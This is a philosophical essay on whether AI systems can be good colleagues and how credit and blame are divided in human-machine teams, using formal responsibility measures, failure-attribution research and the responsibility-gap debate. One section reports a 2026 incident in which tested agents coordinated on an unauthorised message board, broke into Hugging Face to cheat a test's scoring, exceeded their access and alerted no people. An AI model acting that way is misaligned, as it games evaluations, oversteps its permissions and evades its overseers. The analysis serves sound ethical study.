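People sometimes call the robots they work with good colleagues. Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2020 that a robot can be one, because being a good colleague is largely a matter of behaviour, and a robot can be reliable, hold a pleasant conversation and help people to work better. They also think that a colleague's inner life matters less to us than a friend's or a lover's.

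Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, reply that machines can provide only some of what makes colleagues valuable. They argue that present and foreseeable AI systems lack an inner life, equal moral and political standing with people, and robust autonomy, since they cannot decide to quit their jobs or choose their own long-term goals.

These limits matter because colleagues do more than help one another finish tasks. They show solidarity by putting their own concerns aside to support someone else, and Bieber and Unruh doubt that an artificial colleague has anything of its own to put aside. Colleagues also give recognition. Praise for getting through a difficult night shift means more from someone who has worked one, and a program has never found a shift difficult. Bieber and Unruh compare a program that could say all the right things to the friends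 of the main character in the film *The Truman Show*, who turn out to be actors. He would have reason to be upset even if they had played their parts perfectly.

They are more optimistic about shared achievement. They use "achievement" to mean something valuable that agents bring about competently and not merely by luck. Artificial colleagues can help people achieve things they otherwise couldn't. Working with a machine can also take skill of its own, which is a reply to the objection that automation leaves less of the achievement to people. A nurse who can tell an important warning from a trivial one has contributed something the checkers could not, even if the checkers spotted the overdose first.

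Nyholm later suggested that being a good colleague comes in degrees, and that robots might be good colleagues only to a very limited degree. Bieber and Unruh can accept this, but they think machines face hard limits, whereas human colleagues just vary in ability and motivation. They doubt that even a machine with an inner life could fully overcome these limits, because its experience would be so unlike ours. This last argument is less convincing. If a machine gave up something it cared about to support an exhausted nurse, it would be strange to deny that it had shown solidarity just because its experience differed from ours, for example because it had no sense of smell.

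Neither side needs to claim that a good colleague is a morally responsible one. A person can be fully responsible and still be a terrible colleague. Bieber and Unruh also think that sniffer dogs can offer more emotional support than machines, because a dog's experience of life is closer to ours, but nobody would hold one accountable for failing to detect something.

Still, some qualities of a good colleague do bring moral credit. If the nurse stays late to help a new colleague because she sees that he is struggling, she is acting for his sake, and on Arpaly's account that makes her praiseworthy. Bieber and Unruh think machines lack this kind of quality. The reliability and helpfulness that Nyholm and Smids attribute to robots would be enough for a favourable grade, so a ward could truthfully call a checker a good colleague without giving it moral credit.

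### The Hugging Face breach

In a team made up mostly of artificial agents, it is harder to treat each one as someone else's tool. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It reports that OpenAI had set the agents a test of hacking ability in which some tasks were, by mistake, impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

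The agents coordinated their work. They gave one another assignments, took charge of shared tasks and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second. If these agents had intentions at all, their behaviour looks very much like what Bratman describes.

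They were less like a group agent. Several agents acted as coordinators, but they had no settled way to decide for the whole group, and their rules sometimes failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about forty seconds to veto it.

Many agents also seemed willing to help the others at their own expense. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing the test, and one urged another to go ahead because the results could help hundreds. This resembles Herman's example of someone who helps an art thief carry a painting. Helping does not earn moral credit when the project is wrong, even if such generosity might seem admirable in a person. Many of these agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

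The case also differs from Floridi's combinations of neutral acts, because much of what the agents did was wrong in itself. His procedure would still be useful, because it would direct attention to everyone who helped cause the breach, including the people who set the impossible tasks and those who ran the test.

Nyholm's view fits part of the case. OpenAI gave the agents their original goal, and people there had the authority to stop them. But OpenAI did not direct the attack, and once the agents were on the message board, many took assignments from one another. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances, so they may have treated these assignments as legitimate instructions. If so, the developers helped create the agents' habit of cooperating, though they did not choose how the agents would use it.

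### Declining and taking no part

About 500 of the agents on the message board took no part in the attack. They behaved better than the others in the weaker sense of earning a favourable grade. But staying out can be to an agent's credit only if the agent declined to join, which means that it had a chance to join, recognised that chance and decided against it. A nurse who is asleep at home, for example, hasn't refused to give a dangerous dose.

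Many of the 500 probably had no such chance. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. At most about fifty of the 500 that took no part were therefore in this group. Many of the rest may have stopped running before the attack started, and others could have been too busy with their own tasks to consider it.

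The investigation describes one agent that clearly declined to take part. It worked out that another agent was probably uploading malicious data to Hugging Face, judged this wrong and decided to keep away. If it could act for moral reasons, it has a claim to credit that an agent unaware of the attack lacks. But even when an agent clearly refuses, its motive is uncertain. It might call an attack malicious because it cares about the victims, or because its training rewarded it for avoiding anything that looked malicious.

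Some agents refused only part of what the others were doing. One avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought this would be unethical, but carried on using access it should not have had. Another asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A fellow agent vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. The vetoing agent seems to have been the one that had found the way into Hugging Face, so at most it might deserve some credit for the veto.

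The main findings do not include a count of the agents that declined, so it is unclear how many of the 500 refused and how many merely stayed out. The investigators may have missed some refusals, because they relied on AI agents to read most of the enormous records. They warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

A search of the records found that only three to six agents considered alerting people to what was happening, and no agent did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, but they did not look for a way. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Because the agent that refused did not alert people either, even it could deserve only limited credit. A nurse who withholds an overdose has done the right thing so far, but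 if she tells nobody, the patient is still in danger because the next nurse who reads the order may follow it.

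## Calculating each member's share

The nurse and both checkers helped to save the patient, but the rescue needed the nurse and only one of the checkers. Computer scientists and game theorists have proposed formulas to measure such differences. Some also account for what people believed and what they would have had to give up to act differently.

### How close an act was to being decisive

An act is decisive if changing it alone would have changed the result. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), measure how close an act came to this. An act that did not help to cause the result has a degree of responsibility of 0. For any other act, the degree is

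1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the act decisive.

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone. But if five of the others had voted for Mr G, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for Mr B would have been decisive. The number of changes needed, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the actual vote was 6–5, k is 0 for each of the six who voted for Mr B, so their degree is 1. The five who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0, because they did not help to cause Mr B's victory.

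Suppose the nurse on the ward would have given the dose if she had seen no flag. Her decision to withhold it was decisive, so her degree of responsibility for the patient's safety is 1. Each flag would have been decisive if the other checker had stayed silent. That is one change, so each checker's degree is 1/2.

Timing can also affect a member's degree of responsibility. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't, but his degree is 0 because hers broke it first. Similarly, if the nurse put the drug away when she saw the first flag, and the second flag appeared a minute later, the second checker's degree would be 0. Two identical programs could therefore get different degrees just because one was running on a faster computer.

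Chockler and Halpern do not claim that these numbers measure moral responsibility. They deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

### What the agent expected

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the agent's expected degree of responsibility given what it believed before acting. To calculate it, we multiply the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation it thought possible by how likely it thought that situation was, then add up the results.

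Suppose ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought there was a one in ten chance that the live bullets were his, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The choice of beliefs can greatly change the degree of blame. Suppose the patient had received the overdose and died. If it never occurred to the doctor that the order could be wrong, his degree of blame is 0 relative to what he actually believed, but high relative to what he would have believed if he had checked the order. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar doctor and allow either calculation. So the formula does not settle whether he should have checked, which is the question that made his ignorance hard to judge.

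We can do the same calculation for a good result. Suppose two pharmacists each phone the ward about the order, and either call would be enough. The first thinks nobody else has noticed the error, so her expected degree of responsibility is 1. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that a colleague will call too, so hers is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.55. But the second seems to deserve more than about half as much credit as the first. She may even have been more conscientious, since she called although she thought her call was probably unnecessary.

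### Dividing a fixed total

The degrees of responsibility on the ward add up to 2, so they are not shares of the result. We can calculate shares with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the benefits of cooperation. We imagine the members joining the team one at a time and note how much each one improves the result by joining. A member's Shapley value is the average improvement that member makes over all the orders in which the members could join.

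Let the result be worth 1 if the patient is safe and 0 if not. The patient is safe once the team includes the nurse and at least one checker. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Member who makes the patient safe |
|---|---|
| Nurse, checker A, checker B | Checker A |
| Nurse, checker B, checker A | Checker B |
| Checker A, nurse, checker B | Nurse |
| Checker B, nurse, checker A | Nurse |
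| Checker A, checker B, nurse | Nurse |
| Checker B, checker A, nurse | Nurse |

The nurse makes the difference in four of the six orders, so her value is 2/3. Each checker makes the difference in one order, so each has a value of 1/6.

The two measures differ because only the Shapley value divides a fixed total. If the ward had just one checker, the nurse and the checker would both have been indispensable, so each would have a degree of responsibility of 1. But each would have a Shapley value of only 1/2, because the two values must add up to 1.

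This sharing can be useful. A voter has a degree of responsibility of 1 whether her candidate wins 1–0 or 100–99, although in the second case she could fairly point out that others voted for him too. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the Shapley value might capture this difference. If we divide responsibility for the victory equally among those who voted for the winner, she gets 1 in the first case and 1/100 in the second.

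But the shares can also change for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with credit. When the hospital buys a second checker, the nurse's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and with ten checkers it would be 10/11. Her share seems to reflect how hard she would be to replace. She does the same thing each time, and it would be strange if she deserved more credit because the hospital had bought more software.

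### Blame and the cost of avoiding harm

Neither measure considers what it would have cost someone to act differently. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. Few people would blame Bob, even though he could have prevented the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, therefore compare what an agent did with each alternative and calculate

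degree of blameworthiness = d × (N − c)/N

Here d is how much more likely the harm was under the agent's act than under the alternative, or 0 if the alternative would not have made the harm less likely. The alternative's extra cost is c, or 0 if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest result among them.

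Suppose a pharmacist on the night shift notices the doctor's order but says nothing. The risk of serious harm is 0.30 if she stays silent and 0.05 if she alerts the ward, so d is 0.25. Alerting the ward would mean waking a bad-tempered consultant, which has an extra cost of 10. If N is 100, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.25 × 90/100, or 0.225. Without the extra cost, it would be 0.25.

The figure of 0.225 is less precise than it looks because it depends on the choice of N. If N were 20, it would be 0.125, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that how much cost should reduce blame is "somewhat subjective". The formula is more useful for comparisons. A second pharmacist who also stayed silent, but could have alerted the ward by pressing a button, is more to blame whichever value of N we choose.

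This formula also uses only the probabilities before the act, so the pharmacist's degree of blameworthiness is the same whether or not the patient comes to harm. If she misjudged the risk because she had not read the drug's warnings, for instance, we can use the probabilities she should have had in mind, as with the degree of blame.

In the version of Frankfurt's case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If it was certain that Black would succeed, nothing Jones could do would have made Smith's death less likely. So d is 0 and, surprisingly, Jones has no blameworthiness for the death, even though he intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is reasonable, and compare him to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army is certain to install anyway. They add that nobody could really be so certain,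 so in practice his degree of blameworthiness would be above 0.

Frankfurt would surely reject this, since he thought it unreasonable to excuse Jones because of something that had no effect on what he did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say their "blameworthy" may be closer to what others mean by "responsible", but Frankfurt thinks Jones is responsible too. It is better to read the formula as measuring how much harm an agent could have expected to prevent, and how much they would have had to give up to do so. Both often affect how much blame someone deserves, but Jones can deserve blame for murder even if he could not have prevented the death.

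### Groups that could have coordinated

A similar problem arises when other people, rather than someone like Black, make an agent's choice seem pointless. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a hundred fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die out. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and sees no point in holding back, so they all overfish and the fish die out. The formula gives each fisherman a blameworthiness close to 0, although together they are clearly to blame. The same problem could arise on a ward if every nurse stopped reporting false alarms because one more report would change nothing.

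Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by first applying the formula to the whole group. They ask how much less likely the harm would have been if the members had coordinated, and reduce the group's blameworthiness according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group's blameworthiness is low if no two fishermen speak the same language, but high if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

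They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. They want the division to meet three conditions:

1. The members' amounts add up to the group's total.
2. Swapping the members' names makes no difference.
3. If a member adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, she gets at least as much blame in the first.

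A theorem that Young proved in 1985 shows that only the Shapley value meets all three.

In the main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees it would be better if the bill passed, but five members vote no for reasons of their own. One of them thinks each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that the members could have raised these chances by putting pressure on one another. Changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500 units, the group's blameworthiness would be the same but hers would rise to about 0.120. A member with the same beliefs and the original costs who voted yes would still have a blameworthiness of about 0.022, presumably because she could have done more to persuade the others.

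Friedenberg and Halpern mention an objection to the first condition from the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members. A stew may be delicious because of how its flavours combine, without each ingredient supplying a particular amount of the deliciousness. The rescue on the ward is a little like this, because it took both a flag and a nurse who paid attention to it. We can say that two thirds of the rescue was hers only because we decided in advance that the shares had to add up to 1.

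### A formula for praise

The same formula gives the wrong result for credit, because cost reduces blame for failing to act but seems to increase credit for acting. Suppose the pharmacist does alert the ward, which raises the probability that the patient is safe by 0.25, at an extra cost of 10. The formula gives her 0.225 for praise, less than the 0.25 she would get if the call had cost her nothing.

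Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point, and note that people particularly praise someone who risks her life. One way to allow for this is to multiply d by (M + c)/M, where M plays the part of N. The pharmacist would then get 0.275. But a costly act that made a very large difference could score more than 1, which they want to avoid. They suggest instead

d + (1 − d) × (M + c)/M

This does not solve the problem, because the pharmacist's score would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 1.1 = 1.075, which is above 1. A simple fix, not in the paper, is to replace (M + c)/M with c/M. Her score would then be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, and nobody could score more than 1 as long as the extra cost was no greater than M.

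Even a repaired formula would leave the hardest questions open, including what to compare the act with. Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, but he hardly deserves praise for Tom's survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare an act with a default, which is usually doing nothing or doing what people expect. The nurse made a large difference by withholding the dose if the default is to give drugs as the doctor ordered them, but none if the default is what people expect of a nurse who has seen two flags. So we have to decide whether she did more than her job required before we can use the formula.

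Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no praise for a good result that the agent did not intend, so a nurse who withheld the dose because she confused two patients gets none. But suppose the hospital pays a nurse a bonus for each patient who survives the night, and she intends the patient to survive because she wants the bonus. The formula could give her as much praise as a nurse who acted for the patient's sake, even though her act has no moral worth.

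Not every cost increases credit, either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count emotional cost and mental effort as well as danger. A pharmacist who cares so little about patients that she has to force herself to pick up the phone might therefore get more praise than a kind one. Her reluctance makes the call harder, but it may count against her, as Arpaly suggests about Kant's unfeeling man.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

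Developers who build teams of language-model agents have a more practical reason to trace a result to one member, because they want to know what to fix when a team fails. Engineers call this failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such teams and had three experts label the agent and the step that caused each one. They count a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they treat the earliest decisive mistake as the cause.

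By this rule, if both checkers had missed the overdose and the nurse had given it, the doctor's order would be the cause because it came first. A flag from either checker, or a second look by the nurse, would also have saved the patient. The rule is a convenient way to get one answer, and it doesn't show that the others had no part in the harm.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same agents and steps. When a model read the whole record at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average. Random guessing would have been right 29.1% of the time for one kind of team and 12% for the other. Even the best method for finding the step, in which the model went through the record one step at a time, succeeded only 14.2% of the time. The experts themselves were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels.

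Newer methods do better, but the problem is still hard. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that picks out suspicious parts of a long record before a model reads it. It reports that the filter improved accuracy across six existing methods, by 11.2% for finding the agent and 7.7% for finding the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best results yet for finding the step on the failures that Zhang and colleagues collected, but all the methods it compares are still markedly worse at finding the step than the agent.

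Better accuracy would not help much if looking for a single culprit is a mistake. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, studied a team of agents that solved school mathematics problems. Several agents worked out answers and another combined them. Du and Chen expected few failures to have joint causes, but found that 95–98% did. Usually one agent made an error and the agent that combined the answers omitted a step that would have prevented the failure. For this reason, Du and Chen use Chockler and Halpern's degrees, and stress that these are not shares and need not add up to 1.

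Du and Chen also tested language models on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. The models always named a culprit, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". Du and Chen's own method never named one, but they decided the right answers using the same theory of causes and duties that the method uses, which makes its success less impressive. Their results still show that a method that looks for a culprit can easily name one when nobody is at fault.

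Du and Chen count an agent as culpable only if it broke a rule that applied to it and the breach helped cause the harm. When they changed the rules but kept the causes the same, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. On the ward, a checker that flagged only overdoses might have caused harm by missing a dangerous combination of drugs, but it failed in its task only if the hospital had asked it to look for such combinations.

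Other researchers have also moved away from looking for one culprit. *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets a model name several agents or none. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement among annotators as information, not just as error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that sometimes no agent is at fault, because a broken test can make a correct action look like a mistake. It recommends leaving the verdict unresolved if the evidence fits several explanations.

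### Credit assignment in machine learning

Engineers also use the word "credit" when they train AI systems. A program that wins a game of chess has made dozens of moves, some of which may have been bad. Credit assignment means working out which moves, or which connections inside the program, contributed to the win, so that training can strengthen them.

In a team the problem is harder, because the members may all receive the same score. Suppose engineers train two checkers together and reward both whenever a patient stays safe. A checker that never flags anything would still be rewarded if its partner caught every error. To avoid this, the engineers could compare the team's score with the score it would have had if one checker had acted differently, and reward that checker only for the difference. But both checkers flagged the overdose on the ward, and either flag would have been enough,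 so the difference would be zero for each and neither would get credit for its correct warning.

That might be a flaw in the training method, but it would not be unfair to the checkers. This kind of credit determines what the training program changes, and it can go to a single connection in a neural network, which nobody would thank. Moral credit is different, because the nurse on her last night before retiring can deserve it even though there is nothing left to improve.

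### Numbers for a locked cabinet

Suppose the hospital replaces the nurse with a drug cabinet that stays locked whenever a checker flags an order. The cabinet's degree of responsibility for the patient's safety is 1 and its Shapley value is 2/3, both the same as the nurse's. These measures depend only on what would have happened if the members had acted differently or been absent. They cannot show whether a member understood the danger or cared about the patient, so they cannot show that the member was morally responsible.

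Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula seems more promising because it uses the agent's beliefs and costs, but it also lets us fill in beliefs that the agent ought to have had. We could say that a checker that stayed silent ought to have expected a risk of 0.30, choose a cost for sending an alert, and calculate a blameworthiness of 0.225, even if the checker had no beliefs. We would be assuming that the checker was the kind of agent that can be to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern describe blameworthiness in their sense as only one component of moral responsibility.

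With people, we can often take the other components for granted. If two pharmacists both understood the danger and kept silent, one because she was afraid of losing her job and the other because she didn't want to interrupt her tea, the formula helps to explain why the second is more to blame.

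## Blame and credit that seem to belong to no one

Suppose the patient on the ward had been less lucky. The two checkers learn from how the staff respond to them, and for months the nurses have dismissed most of their warnings about large doses. When the doctor prescribes ten times the right dose, neither checker flags it. The nurse has come to rely on them, so she gives the drug, and the patient is seriously harmed. The doctor may well be to blame for his order, but nobody meant the checkers to let such an overdose through, and it is hard to say who is to blame for their failure to flag it.

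A responsibility gap is a case in which blame for a harm seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for being blamed. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would make such cases increasingly common.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers hand over control by telling the operator, usually in a manual, what the machine will do. Even a candle comes with an unwritten manual. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Sometimes neither the operator nor the manufacturer has enough control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into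 a hole, Matthias thinks nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

His argument about learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators cannot predict or control everything it does.
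3. So its makers and operators are not responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias takes his idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza but, unlike them, also requires alternatives. He says that a learning machine's errors belong to the machine and not to its designer, but he does not discuss whether the machine could be to blame for them. The fourth step therefore needs other support, such as Sparrow's argument that nobody can punish a machine.

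To support the second step, Matthias describes how programmers gradually lost control of their programs. An expert system, an older kind of AI program, stores its knowledge as written rules, so a programmer can find a bad rule and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Its makers can test it, but they cannot directly read what it has learned or missed. If it goes on learning by trial and error while people are using it, the test results go out of date, and some errors are unavoidable because the system learns by making them. In genetic programming, a process modelled on evolution writes the program. A program that acts on its own may also be so far from its maker that she hears about a mistake too late to intervene.

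One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learns where people are likely to be waiting. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Another is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

Matthias argues that human experts cannot check everything such machines decide, because people build many of them for places where there is no expert, or for tasks that are too fast for one. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, which clinics would not need if they each had a pathologist to check it. He also thinks that people will not give these machines up, because simpler ones could not do the same work.

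The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody had enough control". Matthias says in a footnote that statistics about how well lifts usually perform do not help, because they cannot guarantee that a lift will never make a mistake. But people are often responsible for risks even when they cannot predict the result. A doctor may prescribe a drug that damages the kidneys of one patient in a hundred. She cannot know which patient it will be, but she decides whether the risk is worth taking, and she may be to blame if she does not monitor her patients' kidneys. A hospital that installs a learning checker can foresee that the checker will sometimes learn the wrong thing, even if nobody can foresee what.

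Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of his argument. But strict liability could make a manufacturer compensate a patient injured by a checker's unpredictable mistake, even if no one is to blame for it.

### Responsibility for using the machine

The most direct reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for deciding to use a machine and for how they set it up. On the ward, the manufacturer let the checkers treat every dismissed warning as wrong, although busy nurses dismiss correct warnings too. The hospital could have tested the checkers every month with a few obviously dangerous orders. If it did not, the checkers' silence is partly due to ordinary carelessness.

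Matthias accepts some of this. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what a particular lift did. The separation seems too sharp. When Hart's drunken captain started drinking, he could not have known when or how his ship would sink, yet he is responsible for the deaths as well as the drinking. Someone who carelessly creates a risk can also be to blame for the harm that follows, if it is the kind of harm that made the risk worth worrying about.

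This reply does not help if everyone was careful. Suppose the manufacturer tested the checkers thoroughly, the hospital monitored them, and patients were much safer with them. The checkers still learned to ignore one kind of overdose, and one patient was harmed. Nobody seems to be at fault. But blameless accidents were common long before there were learning machines, and it is not obvious that anyone should be blamed for this one, any more than for the Mars vehicle falling into a hole.

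To show that there is a gap here, we have to explain why blame still seems called for. One explanation is that the checkers were doing work that people used to do. A pharmacist who stopped warning the ward about overdoses because the nurses kept ignoring her would be to blame. Now that a program has replaced her, nobody is to blame in her place. Blame seems even more called for in Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, because it is hard to think of the bombing as bad luck, like a storm.

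However, if a machine is not a moral agent, it cannot do wrong in the way the pharmacist or a human pilot can. Its act may be terrible without being a wrong that someone must answer for. In that case, when everyone has been careful, people notice a gap between how much they want to blame someone and how much blame anyone deserves. This gap can still cause trouble, because people who want someone to blame may choose the wrong person.

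### Denying the gap, or stepping into it

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies into those that doubt there are responsibility gaps, those that accept them but see little reason for concern, and those that find them worrying. Daniel Tigard is one of the doubters. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that no such gap exists because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. He thinks pessimists and optimists both wrongly assume that there is a gap. The most pessimistic writers want to scale back AI systems drastically or stop using them because of it, while the optimists try to bridge it.

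People do adapt how they hold others responsible. For instance, they hold companies to account, although a company has no body or face. After the overdose, a flexible ward could question the manufacturer, correct the checkers, compensate the patient and change its own practices, without first deciding whether a program can be a moral agent. So Tigard's conclusion is plausible if responsibility means that someone can answer for what happened. It is less plausible if responsibility means blame, because flexibility doesn't make it fair to resent a person who took all reasonable care.

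Another reply is that someone can take responsibility without being at fault. Suppose a firework startles your well-trained dog and the dog breaks your neighbour's window. You were not careless, but you would probably apologise and offer to pay, and your neighbour would think badly of you if you said it had nothing to do with you. The hospital's director could likewise say that the checkers belonged to the hospital, explain to the patient what went wrong, and promise to put it right.

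Matthias's account of ordinary machines already includes something like this, since he thinks an operator accepts responsibility for a machine by using it according to the manual. He would object that she can accept it only because she knows from the manual what to expect. But people can promise to cover losses they cannot predict, as insurance companies routinely do.

Taking responsibility in this way can give the patient an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen again, but it cannot make the director blameworthy. If she resigned, the patient's family might feel that justice had been done, but they would be wrong to infer that she had been careless. Her offer could even do harm if it led people to stop looking for an engineer who really had been careless.

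### The achievement gap

When things go well, people may wonder instead who deserves the credit. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm think that automation can leave workers with an "achievement gap". Their work produces something valuable, but they can no longer claim it as their achievement.

Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how far it came from the person's own contribution rather than luck, how much effort or time she put in, and whether she did it voluntarily. They think automation mainly threatens the first three. If a hospital pharmacist used to work out each patient's dose herself and now maintains a program that does it, the patients may be safer, but she contributes less directly to their treatment and no longer does the harder thinking. She would lose even more if she only followed the program's instructions, like a warehouse worker who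 walks a route an algorithm planned.

People who design and supervise the machines may lose some credit too, though less. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its makers can take credit for building it, but it is harder to credit them with its best moves, because it had learned strategies that surprised them. Lee retired three years later because he thought he could no longer compete with machines.

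Less effort does not always mean a smaller achievement. A professional runner may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but only because she has trained for years. Automation can also shift effort to other work, as when the pharmacist uses the time she saves to talk to patients about their medicines. Danaher and Nyholm would say that this extra effort makes up for the loss only if the new work is valuable enough. That seems right, but talking to patients may well be as valuable as calculating doses.

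Tigard shares their general concern about automation and meaningful work, but in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* he argues that the claim about gaps is much less worrying because it rests on several conceptual ambiguities. One is whether a gap means that a job has lost one achievement or that it now offers less achievement overall. The pharmacist has clearly lost one achievement, but whether her job now offers less achievement overall depends on what she does with her time.

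Achievement also differs from moral credit. Lee's victories were great achievements, but they did not make him morally praiseworthy. In the original case, a nurse who has seen two flags needs little skill to withhold the dose, so doing it is hardly an achievement, but she can deserve moral credit if she acts out of concern for the patient. Even if the achievement of spotting the error belongs to the checkers, she may deserve just as much moral credit.

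### Blame without credit

Danaher and Nyholm are also among the many authors of a short article about generative AI, the kind of program that produces text or images on request. In it, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that people who use such programs can be fully to blame for bad results but often deserve little credit for good ones. Their reasoning is roughly this:

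1. A person can be to blame for a bad result because she was reckless or negligent, even if she put no effort or skill into producing it.
2. A person deserves credit for a good result only if she showed some effort or talent, or made some sacrifice, to bring it about.
3. People can use generative AI to produce good text with little effort, talent or sacrifice.
4. So they may deserve little credit for the good text they produce this way, but just as much blame as anyone else for the bad text.

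This asymmetry differs from Susan Wolf's, which is about whether praise and blame require the ability to do otherwise. Here the person could easily have done otherwise in both cases.

Scientific publishing illustrates the argument. Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss four conditions that medical journal editors recommend for authorship. A language model can arguably meet two of them, by helping with the analysis and by drafting the article. But an author must also approve the final version and answer for its accuracy, which a model cannot do in the sense the editors intend. A scientist who puts her name to an article that a model mostly wrote is therefore accountable for every error in it, but can take little credit for the writing. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think authors should disclose how they used a model, partly so readers can judge how much credit is due.

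The second premise is convincing for credit as a writer but doubtful for moral credit. In Telech's example, Alicia spends hours helping Bader with his asylum application. Suppose she uses a chatbot instead and finishes in twenty minutes. She deserves less credit for the writing, but she may care about Bader just as much, and it would be odd to spend hours on something she could do equally well in minutes. We lose the good evidence of her concern that those hours of work provided, but on Arpaly's account moral credit depends on the concern itself, not on the evidence for it.

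The first premise is easier to accept. If Bader lost his case because the chatbot invented a date and Alicia didn't check it, she could not defend herself by saying she had written hardly any of the text. Having written so little was, if anything, a reason to check more carefully.

The same asymmetry between credit and blame arises without AI. A doctor who copies a dose from a reference book deserves little credit for getting it right, but a good deal of blame if he copies it from the wrong page. Generative AI makes the asymmetry more important because it can do much more of the work than a reference book can.

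### Whether the two gaps have the same structure

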